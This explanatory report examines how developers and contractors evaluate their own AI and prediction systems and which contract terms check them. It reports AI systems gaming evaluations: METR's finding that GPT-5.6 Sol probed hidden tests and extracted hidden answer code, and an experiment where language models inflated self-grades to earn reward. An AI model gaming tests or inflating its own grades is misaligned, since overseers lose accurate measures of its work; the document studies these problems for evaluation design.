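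In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the principal gets a rough evaluation of the provider's work and can then pay for a more thorough one. The contract specifies in advance how that decision will depend on the rough result. If the provider supplied the rough result itself, it could try to report one that made a thorough evaluation less likely.

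## What happens when AI developers measure their own systems

In the models, a builder that reports its own score inflates it when doing so is easy and a higher score earns more money. Outsiders can partly check whether AI developers do this by repeating tests whose results the developers reported for their own systems. The cases below bear only indirectly on bundled contracts, because none of the developers is known to have been paid by the point, as the invented hospital's contractor was.

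### Eight scores on a science benchmark

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared its own results on the benchmark with published ones for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer and looked for the developer's score in release papers, blog posts and documentation. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

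| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
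| R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Six of the developers' published scores are higher than Epoch AI's and two are lower. For each model, Epoch AI calculated the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if Epoch AI's score were right. That probability was at least 32% for every model, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

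Overall, the scores slightly favour the developers. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven remaining developers reported a higher score than the outside test found, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors in the seven comparisons are independent, chance would produce an average gap that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true average inflation of one point would take nearly 60 such comparisons.

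The test could also miss moderate inflation of a single score. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer's score had to be about four to six points too high to count as significant. The hypothetical contractor that reported the best of five samples gained only 3.3 points, which this test would usually have missed. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers had raised their scores another way, by asking the model each question many times and counting its most common answer.

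The close agreement is good evidence that these developers reported their GPQA results accurately. It is much weaker evidence about tests that only the developer can run. Anyone with access to a model can repeat GPQA, so a developer that exaggerated badly would be at high risk of being caught. The comparison also can't detect whether a model was trained on the questions, because both scores would then be too high.

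### How the setup and the scoring rule change a result

A developer that reports its results accurately still has to decide how to run the test, and that decision can greatly change the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness called the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

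The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scores 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Scores in the standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting, but the setting has little effect in the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score is 96.7%. Provider Adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

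ARC Prize ran both tests, published both sets of results and explained why it used two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so their scores can be compared fairly. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. A customer who plans to use those features may care more about the 99.9% score, while one choosing between models may care more about the 62.7%.

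OpenAI gave the score as 99.9% in its launch announcement. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how this figure spread alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which the newly launched model scored 62.7% rather than 99.9%. That is still a large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses.

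Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

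| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it published all three estimates and considers none of them robust. Even under a fixed rule, the result depends on how many cheating attempts the evaluator detects. Excluding those attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

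METR's own test had failed to give a clear answer, but METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside evaluator was relying to some extent on the developer's measurements.

A developer could have run the same test without looking for cheating and published a figure more than 20 times as high as the standard estimate. Nobody at the company would have had to falsify anything, because the AI system had inflated the score by cheating. In these two cases, outsiders measured the systems and disclosed their choices, whereas a builder under a bundled contract might disclose only the result.

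### Anthropic's rating of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports three measurements the company made itself. One is the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models perform. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic rated its research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

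The 26% figure depends on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, which may look much like supervision in practice. A more generous reading of "leads" would raise the 26%, but it would not change the company's other headline figure, that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, because that figure includes both levels.

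Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. It's hard to say which way any bias would run. A high figure might impress investors, but it might also strengthen the case for regulation, and Anthropic published it while its chief executive was calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace. The models could also make mistakes unrelated to the company's interests.

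METR later studied the same subject from inside the company, using confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

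METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares Anthropic's own judgement of the models it had in mid-July 2026 with that of an outsider with unusually good access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models were low, but it doubted how Anthropic had applied its own early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

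### The Epic sepsis model

The longest public record of a developer's claims and outside checks is about a hospital system much like the one in the invented contract. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

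*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that, besides the low AUROC of 0.63, they found that the model detected 33% of the patients with sepsis and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add that it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. For 1,000 patients, these percentages imply about 65 with sepsis and 180 alerts. About 22 of the alerts would be correct, and the model would miss more than 40 patients with sepsis.

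*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version produced figures from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good). With so much variation between hospitals, a vendor could report an accurate figure from one hospital and still mislead a buyer at another. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that buyers of prediction systems in general often can't rely on the vendor's performance figures, because vendors have usually developed the systems for a different population, task or setting from the buyer's.

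Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons why the first version of Epic's model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. Its results may not have carried over to other hospitals. Epic had compared its predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well without giving much warning. All three problems could result from poor design, without any intent to mislead. They also involve decisions that Epic made as both builder and evaluator, and an evaluator with no stake in the model might have questioned those decisions sooner.

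Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at its three test sites. They then tested the model at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital visits, of which 7,401 involved sepsis, and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. One was below Epic's range, one was within it, and two were above it. The second version also did better than the first on every measure at every site.

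This is as clear a case of accurate self-reporting as the GPQA comparison, though Wong and colleagues point out a possible bias in their results. The hospitals were already using the alerts during the study. An alert might have led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came in, which suggests this effect was small.

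The accurate AUROC was a poor guide to how the alerts would work in practice. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts. The AUROC also depended on the counting method. Wong and colleagues got 0.82 to 0.92 when they counted each hospital visit once, but 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay.

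Epic, which built the model, recommends ignoring its scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They disclosed that this removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, which left fewer cases for the model to miss. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases. The recommendation may be medically sensible, but a hospital that saw only the 60% figure would overestimate how many sepsis cases the model catches.

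Outside studies don't always agree either. Dutta and colleagues, whose Boston-area study also tested an Epic model, found that the AUROC dropped by 0.14 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. Wong and colleagues made nearly the same comparison and found a drop of at most 0.02 at any site. The two teams studied different hospitals, and only one of them ran the model silently. A buyer who compared a vendor's claim with just one of these studies could reach the wrong conclusion.

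Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence. According to Epic, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Language models that grade themselves

Hospitals and AI companies differ in too many ways for outsiders to isolate the effect of an incentive. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied this effect in a controlled experiment, using language models in place of firms. Africa works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement that determines one's reward instead of doing the task.

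They first prove a simple result about an agent that can set its own reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and manipulation always earns 1. The agent discounts each later reward by a factor γ, so manipulating every time is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. Working honestly once and manipulating from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. The agent therefore always manipulates. The assumptions make this almost inevitable, since manipulation is free, always possible and never punished.

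Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds, and after each round the training method made whatever had earned an above-average reward more likely. There were three conditions:

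| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions use the same self-grading instructions, so any difference in their results should come from the link between grade and reward.

On the summaries, the self-rewarding Llama model's reward soon rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, it reached about 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to manipulation sooner when it is less clear what a good answer is.

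In the Honest condition, where the self-grade had no effect on the reward, grade inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so the link to the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92. Part of the 0.55 may come from the outside measure, which scores a summary by how closely its wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words would get a low score, making the model look overconfident. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answers are clear, grade inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

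One of the Mistral model's results seems less bad, since the model kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflation as two separate sources of reward. But in this condition a correct answer received no reward unless the model also gave it a high grade, so the model probably just kept an ability it had before training.

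The invented hospital pays for the sum of true performance and inflation, so its contractor gains from both, whereas the experiment's Selfgrade condition in effect rewards only the grade, and good work brings nothing extra. The experiment therefore shows that even small models, without any plan to deceive, learn to inflate a grade that determines their reward, but not how they would divide their effort if honest work were rewarded too. Africa and Ting also warn that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. A model that understood its situation might even inflate grades that don't affect its reward, to influence whether the developer releases it.

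### Intent and the effect of the contract

Epic had much the same commercial interest in reporting good results for both versions of its sepsis model. The first version did much worse in some outside tests than in Epic's own, while the second did about as well in outside tests as in Epic's. The conflict of interest alone therefore can't explain the first version's gap. Epic had redesigned the model, and after 2021 it also had reason to expect that researchers would check its next claim. The published comparisons can't separate these two possible explanations for the second version's smaller gap.

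Evidence of what anyone at a company intended would have to come from internal records, such as records of unreported test runs or of the date the company chose a definition.

To measure the effect of a bundled contract, researchers would need to compare builders that report their own scores with similar builders whose scores come from someone else. Both groups would need the same pay and an independent measure of their true performance. None of the commercial cases allows this comparison, although studies of paid auditors in other industries have come closer.

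The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because outsiders mostly check public benchmarks and widely used products, where developers can expect scrutiny and have good reason to be careful. A contractor that reports to a single hospital, on patient records that nobody else is allowed to see, faces much less risk of exposure. No one knows how accurate such reports usually are.

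## Checks on a builder that keeps the evaluation role

A hospital may leave the testing to its contractor to save money, or because the contractor knows best where the system is likely to fail. The hospital can still limit what the contractor decides by fixing the test in advance, keeping the test data, checking some of the reports, or making the fee depend on later results. Each of these checks requires the hospital to observe something for itself.

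### A fixed test on data the buyer keeps

The cheapest check is to write the test into the contract. Before the contractor has a system to test, the parties agree on the definition of deterioration, which patients count, the metric and the number of test runs. This stops the contractor from choosing the definition later, a choice worth up to 90,000 dollars to it in the invented contract.

The hospital has to know enough to judge the plan, or the contractor will in effect write it. Both sides also lose flexibility if clinicians later find that the definition misses an important group of patients. The hospital can't see test runs that the contractor doesn't report. A contractor that already has the records can try several plans privately and propose the one that gives the best score, so the parties should agree on the plan before they share any data.

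The owner of a benchmark can at least require companies to say when nobody has checked a result. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies that run an MLPerf benchmark on their own products to disclose that a result is unverified if they haven't submitted it for review.

A stronger term lets the hospital keep a held-out test. The contractor still runs the test, but only after delivering the system, and on records it has never seen. Truong, Wang and colleagues give an example of what can happen without a held-out test in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. The paper recommends keeping a test's questions and answers secret while publishing what the test measures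 and why people should trust it. The US standards agency NIST comes fairly close to this in its face recognition tests. It often keeps the data secret even after a test is over, but publishes detailed results.

Held-out data can take a long time to prepare. If a clinician needs half an hour to decide whether a patient deteriorated, a test on 2,000 patients takes 1,000 hours of clinicians' time. The data may also stop being secret after the first test. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, the buyer has to send it every test question, and Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can log them. The buyer avoids this only if the system runs on the buyer's own computers.

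### What repeated scoring gives away

A builder can learn about a secret test from its scores alone. Suppose the hospital gives the contractor the records of 200 test patients, half of whom deteriorated, but withholds the outcomes. The contractor submits 100 sets of random guesses and gets a score for each set. It reverses every set that scored below 50%, then uses the most common guess for each patient as its prediction. These predictions would be right for about 71% of the test patients, although the method would do no better than a coin toss on other patients. At 10,000 dollars a point, the extra 21 points would be worth 210,000 dollars. With 2,000 test patients, the same method would be right for only about 57%.

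*The Ladder* (2015) describes how scores in machine-learning competitions leak information about the hidden answers, which later submissions can use. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if a developer fixes k programs in advance and tests them on n cases, the largest error in their scores grows roughly with √(log k / n). If the developer designs each program after seeing the previous scores, the error can grow with √(k/n), and this bound is useless once k reaches n. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, ARC Prize had given out about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks.

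In practice the damage has often been small. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites a study of the competition site Kaggle that found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification contests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks, accuracy generally fell, but the models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. Those results come mostly from people trying to build better classifiers, however, and a contractor paid for each point of score has more reason to exploit the scores deliberately.

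The buyer can reveal less about the test results. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data and ranks them at the end on another part. The hospital could likewise base the fee on records that it uses only once. It could also announce a score only when that score beats the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that announcing only improvements works well if the benchmark has a small, fixed number of criteria, because the test set then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more criteria, and a best score for every way of weighting them, the required size can grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. A hospital that wants separate scores for accuracy, speed and each group of patients therefore needs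 a much larger test set or fewer submissions.

### Inspecting some of the reports

The hospital can instead let the contractor report its own score and repeat the test for a random sample of reports. In another invented contract, a good report earns the contractor 10, an honest poor report earns 4, and a lie that an inspection exposes earns 0. The hospital inspects good reports with probability p, and an inspection always exposes a lie. If the system has done badly, lying earns 10(1 − p) on average and honesty earns 4, so lying is not worthwhile if

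10(1 − p) ≤ 4.

The hospital must therefore inspect at least 60% of good reports. If a builder caught lying must also pay a penalty of 20, lying earns 10(1 − p) − 20p, and inspecting 20% is enough. Each inspection costs 3, so the penalty cuts the hospital's average inspection cost per good report from 1.8 to 0.6.

For a penalty F, the required probability is 6/(10 + F). It doubles if an inspection exposes only half of all lies.

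| Penalty the contractor can actually pay | Inspections needed if every inspection exposes a lie | Inspections needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Not even 100% is enough |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 10% | 20% |

A penalty deters a contractor only up to the amount it can pay. If the contract sets a penalty of 20 but the firm would go bankrupt after paying 5, lying still earns it 7 on average when the buyer inspects 20% of reports, compared with 4 for honesty. Limited liability thus makes inspection expensive for buyers of small firms' work. A deposit or an insurer's guarantee would help, though a small firm may not be able to afford either.

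The hospital could also raise the pay for honestly reporting a poor system. If it paid 7 instead of 4, it would need to inspect only 30% of good reports, even with no penalty. But the contractor would then gain only 3, instead of 6, from building a good system, so it would have less reason to build one.

An honest report can look like a lie by chance, because a second test rarely gives exactly the same score. If each inspection has a 5% chance of making an honest report look like a lie, an honest contractor loses 0.3 on average at the lowest inspection rate that deters lying, whatever the penalty. The contractor has a 3% chance of losing 10 if there is no penalty, and a 1% chance of losing 30 if the penalty is 20. A small firm may fear the larger but less likely loss more.

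Limited liability caps punishments but not rewards. The hospital could pay 4 for any report it doesn't inspect, 64 for a good report that an inspection confirms, and 0 for an exposed lie. If it inspects 10% of good reports, a contractor with a good system still earns 10 on average. A contractor that lies about a bad system earns 3.6 on average, less than the 4 it would get for admitting the system is bad. If the reward were 604 instead of 64, inspecting 1% of good reports would be enough.

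*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* shows that a buyer can always save by inspecting less often and promising to pay more when it does inspect, so no contract of this kind is best unless inspection is free or unnecessary. In practice, the buyer would run out of money, and any risk-averse provider would refuse. The paper considers two restrictions, either of which ensures that a best contract exists. The first forbids the buyer to pay more after an inspection than without one. The second is that the buyer can't commit itself to an inspection rate, which seems realistic for a hospital. If the threat of inspection works, inspections find no lies, and the hospital will be tempted to save money by stopping them, so the contractor has to be able to see that they continue.

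### A cheap measurement before an expensive one

Under an adaptive contract, the buyer uses a cheap, rough measurement to decide whether to pay for a more precise one, whereas random inspection ignores the contents of the report. In the paper, the provider secretly chooses among AI models of different quality and cost. The buyer pays the provider based on the first result or, after an inspection, on both results. It can't fine the provider.

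*Clause for Concern*, an earlier version by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of AI-written code. Trying to compile the code costs almost nothing, while having a skilled programmer read it costs more but reveals more. Garbuz and colleagues distinguish these checks from inspecting the provider's actions, which would mean finding out which model it used. A hospital could likewise repeat its contractor's test or ask for the logs of every run. The logs could reveal discarded runs that a repeated test would miss, but only if they are complete.

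The cost of inspection can use up the buyer's entire gain. If good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, the two together could gain 1. But if the rough measurement provides no information and an inspection costs 1, the buyer has to spend 1 on the inspection and 1 on the provider, and gains nothing.

An inspection is worth buying only if at least one of its possible results would lead to a payment. Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives efficient methods for two cases. In the first, the provider has only a few models to choose from. In the second, the two measurements are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model, so the contract needs to pay for at most one rough result and one precise result.

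The first experiment used data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts for which evaluators compare a model's answer with a reference answer. The provider could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The rough measurement was whether the answer had more than 250 characters, and the precise one was a human comparison. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The buyer sent every short answer for comparison and paid $0.47 if it beat the reference. The provider then chose GPT-4o, and the buyer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without this flexibility. These figures are based on an assumed value of $2 for an answer better than the reference.

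The second experiment used 500 software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench and six OpenAI models. The buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When testing was cheap, the best policy was to run the extra tests if the model had passed both initial tests. At a higher price, it was better to run them if the model had failed both, and at a still higher price, it was best never to run them. When the numbers of tests could vary, three initial tests and 17 further ones worked best.

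In these experiments, the buyer makes both measurements. If a hospital uses the contractor's own score as its rough measurement, it has to inspect good reports, even where the experimental results would favour inspecting bad ones.

### Benchmarks drawn at random

All these checks concern tasks the buyer knows about, but a builder may know of important tasks the buyer has never considered. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), ask how an evaluator could get a developer to work on those too. If the evaluator publishes its test tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If it keeps them secret and draws one at random, the developer's best strategy is to maximise its average performance over the tasks it thinks might appear, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

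The method works by letting the developer overestimate what the evaluator can test. The hospital's contractor may know that the system does badly on dialysis patients, while the hospital has no test for them. As long as the contractor thinks such a test might exist, it has a reason to fix the problem. If the weight it expects each task to carry in the evaluation matches the task's real importance to society, its choices are also the best possible for society. Truong and colleagues show that the loss from mistaken beliefs is at most 4B times the distance between the expected and real weights, where B is the largest score difference between two models on any task and the distance runs from 0 to 1.

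A score based on a single task is very noisy. If scores have variance σ² across tasks, the average over k randomly drawn tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, provided the evaluator has many more than k tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error is about 20 points for one task, 10 for four, and 2 for 100. A risk-averse contractor will want extra pay to accept a fee based on four tasks.

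More tasks make the score more precise but tell the developer more about what the evaluator measures. After t rounds of k tasks, the developer has seen kt of them. If N is the number of tasks that matter, Truong and colleagues show that under their assumptions the loss is at most

4B × kt/(kt + N).

Since no loss can exceed B, this guarantee is meaningful only until the developer has seen N/3 tasks, where N is the total number of tasks. If N is 400, that takes about 33 rounds at four tasks a round, or about eight rounds at 16.

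Evaluators can make up for the leak by finding out what their tests miss, for instance from users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill the gaps. The faster they do this, the more tasks they can safely reveal in each round. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, for an evaluator that knew only four of the eight skills involved. The loss kept growing without correction, but with correction it rose at first and then fell.

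Adding tasks quickly is hard. HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secret tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator. For a hospital with one contract, the method means keeping a broad set of test cases and not revealing how broad it is.

### Making the builder pay to be tested

A builder often knows before the official test whether its system works well. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) designs contracts that use this knowledge. A developer decides whether to pay for a test and earns a reward that depends on the result. The main example is a drug company that can run a $10 million trial, in which an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance.

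If a trial costs 10 million dollars and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, a company's decision to test a drug it knows is ineffective depends on how much approval is worth. At 100 million, the company expects to earn 5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. At 1 billion, it expects to earn 50 million, so it does. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is as accurate as before. Lowering an ineffective drug's chance of approval to 0.5% makes it unprofitable again to test drugs known to be ineffective.

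The contract therefore has to ensure that a developer with a bad product expects to earn no more than the test costs it. The reward divided by the cost of the test is then an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad. Bates and colleagues show that a regulator that doesn't know how many products are bad gets the best worst-case result from exactly these contracts. If the regulator lets developers choose among them, a developer with a good product picks an all-or-nothing reward based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are if the product is good with how probable they are if it is bad. Saig and colleagues arrive at the same statistical test for a provider choosing between two levels of effort.

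A risk-averse developer is even less likely to opt in with a bad product, but some with good products will opt out too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies this decision.

AI tests are often much cheaper than drug trials, which makes bluffing more attractive. Suppose approval by the hospital is worth 500,000 dollars to a contractor, the test costs the contractor 5,000, and a useless system has a 5% chance of passing. Bluffing then earns 25,000 on average before the cost of the test, so the hospital would have to add a non-refundable entry fee of 20,000 to remove the expected profit. A contractor whose system has an 80% chance of passing would gladly pay the fee, but a contractor with an equally good system would be shut out if it couldn't raise the 20,000.

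The developer in this model can't tamper with the data. If the hospital's contractor could secretly run the test five times and submit the best result, a useless system would pass about 23% of the time, and the fee would no longer deter the contractor from submitting it. The hospital must therefore observe every run. It must also know roughly what approval is worth to the contractor, because that determines how strict the test or how large the fee has to be.

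### When the client can leave at any time

Customers often use an AI model for as long as it seems to work, without a fixed term. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that this open-ended use can make otherwise sensible contracts fail. In the setting they study, the provider promises an expensive model but can secretly use a cheaper one, and the customer sees only whether each task succeeds.

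Paying for each success fails if the client leaves after the first one. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses, and the cheaper model may cost less in total to reach that success. In data from a public leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost 3.4 times as much as its Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeded only 1.2 times as often. Paying only if every task succeeds fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider is then never paid.

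Velasevic and colleagues find the contract with the smallest maximum payment that works however the client decides to leave. The client pays a fixed sum on leaving if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. Suppose, for illustration, that the promised model succeeds 80% of the time and the cheap one 50%. The odds in favour of the cheap model start at 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The client pays if the final odds are at most 1, which happens when at least about two-thirds of the tasks have succeeded.

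If the client leaves after the first success, the provider is paid only when the first attempt succeeds, which has a probability of 80% with the promised model and 50% with the cheap one. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider needs at least two successes before that failure, and the probabilities are 64% and 25%. The provider is paid more often with the promised model in both cases, so a large enough payment makes that model worth using. The minimum payment for each way of leaving is the extra cost of the promised model divided by the difference between the two probabilities, and the client has to offer the highest of these minimums.

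An honest provider still goes unpaid 36% of the time if the client leaves after the first failure. The client can agree to withhold payment only when the odds exceed 20, which guarantees that an honest provider goes unpaid at most 5% of the time. But this rule also protects dishonest providers, so the payment would have to be about five times as large for a client that leaves after the first success.

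The client also needs to know how often each model succeeds. If the client doesn't know this, the provider can promise a minimum average quality, and the client can use the results alone to gather evidence against that promise. An honest provider gets the same guarantee, although the payment may have to be larger.

On the leaderboard data, a contract designed to deter the provider from using one cheaper Claude model also deterred it from using any other Claude model listed. In the simulations, though, some contracts failed to deter the use of a model that was both worse and more expensive than the one they were designed against. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the client has enough bargaining power to impose such terms. The client also has to judge for itself whether each task succeeded, because a provider that reported its own successes could use the cheap model and report whatever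 record would earn the payment.

### Paying after the system has been in use

The hospital could also hold back 300,000 of the 500,000-dollar base fee for a year and pay it only if the system does well on the wards, or demand a warranty under which the contractor repays part of the fee if it doesn't. Holding money back is safer for the hospital than a warranty, because the contractor may be bankrupt by the time it owes a repayment. But a contractor that borrows at 10% will need about 30,000 dollars more to cover a year's interest, and a firm that can't borrow may not bid.

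*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) compares paying a developer at the end with paying in instalments as evidence comes in. It extends the model by Bates and colleagues to developers that can stop collecting evidence whenever they like. If the principal pays only at the end, the amount due can fall as well as rise. The principal can't take back instalments, so it has to allow for evidence that temporarily looks good by chance.

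The evidence starts at 1, and with a bad product the probability that it ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. The principal can therefore promise a payment at each of several levels, as long as the payments, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the developer's entry cost. With an entry cost of 10, it could pay 5 when the evidence reaches 2, another 30 at 10 and another 90 at 20, because 5/2 + 30/10 + 90/20 = 10. A developer with a good product then gets some of its money early, while one with a bad product can't expect to profit, whenever it chooses to stop.

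The mathematics applies to evidence about the product, but results on a hospital ward also depend on the staff, the patients, the record-keeping and luck. Suppose the warranty is breached if the system flags fewer than 75 of the next 100 patients who deteriorate. A system that flags 80% in the long run would breach it about 9% of the time by chance, and one that flags only 70% would meet it about 16% of the time.

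Preventing deterioration can also lower the system's measured success rate. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody were alerted, the system flags 80 of them, and the nurses act in time to save 40. The records will show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the system flagged 40. Its measured success rate is 67% instead of 80%, and the contractor owes a refund because the nurses acted on the alarms. Running the system silently for the first few months would avoid this, but patients wouldn't benefit from the alarms during that time.

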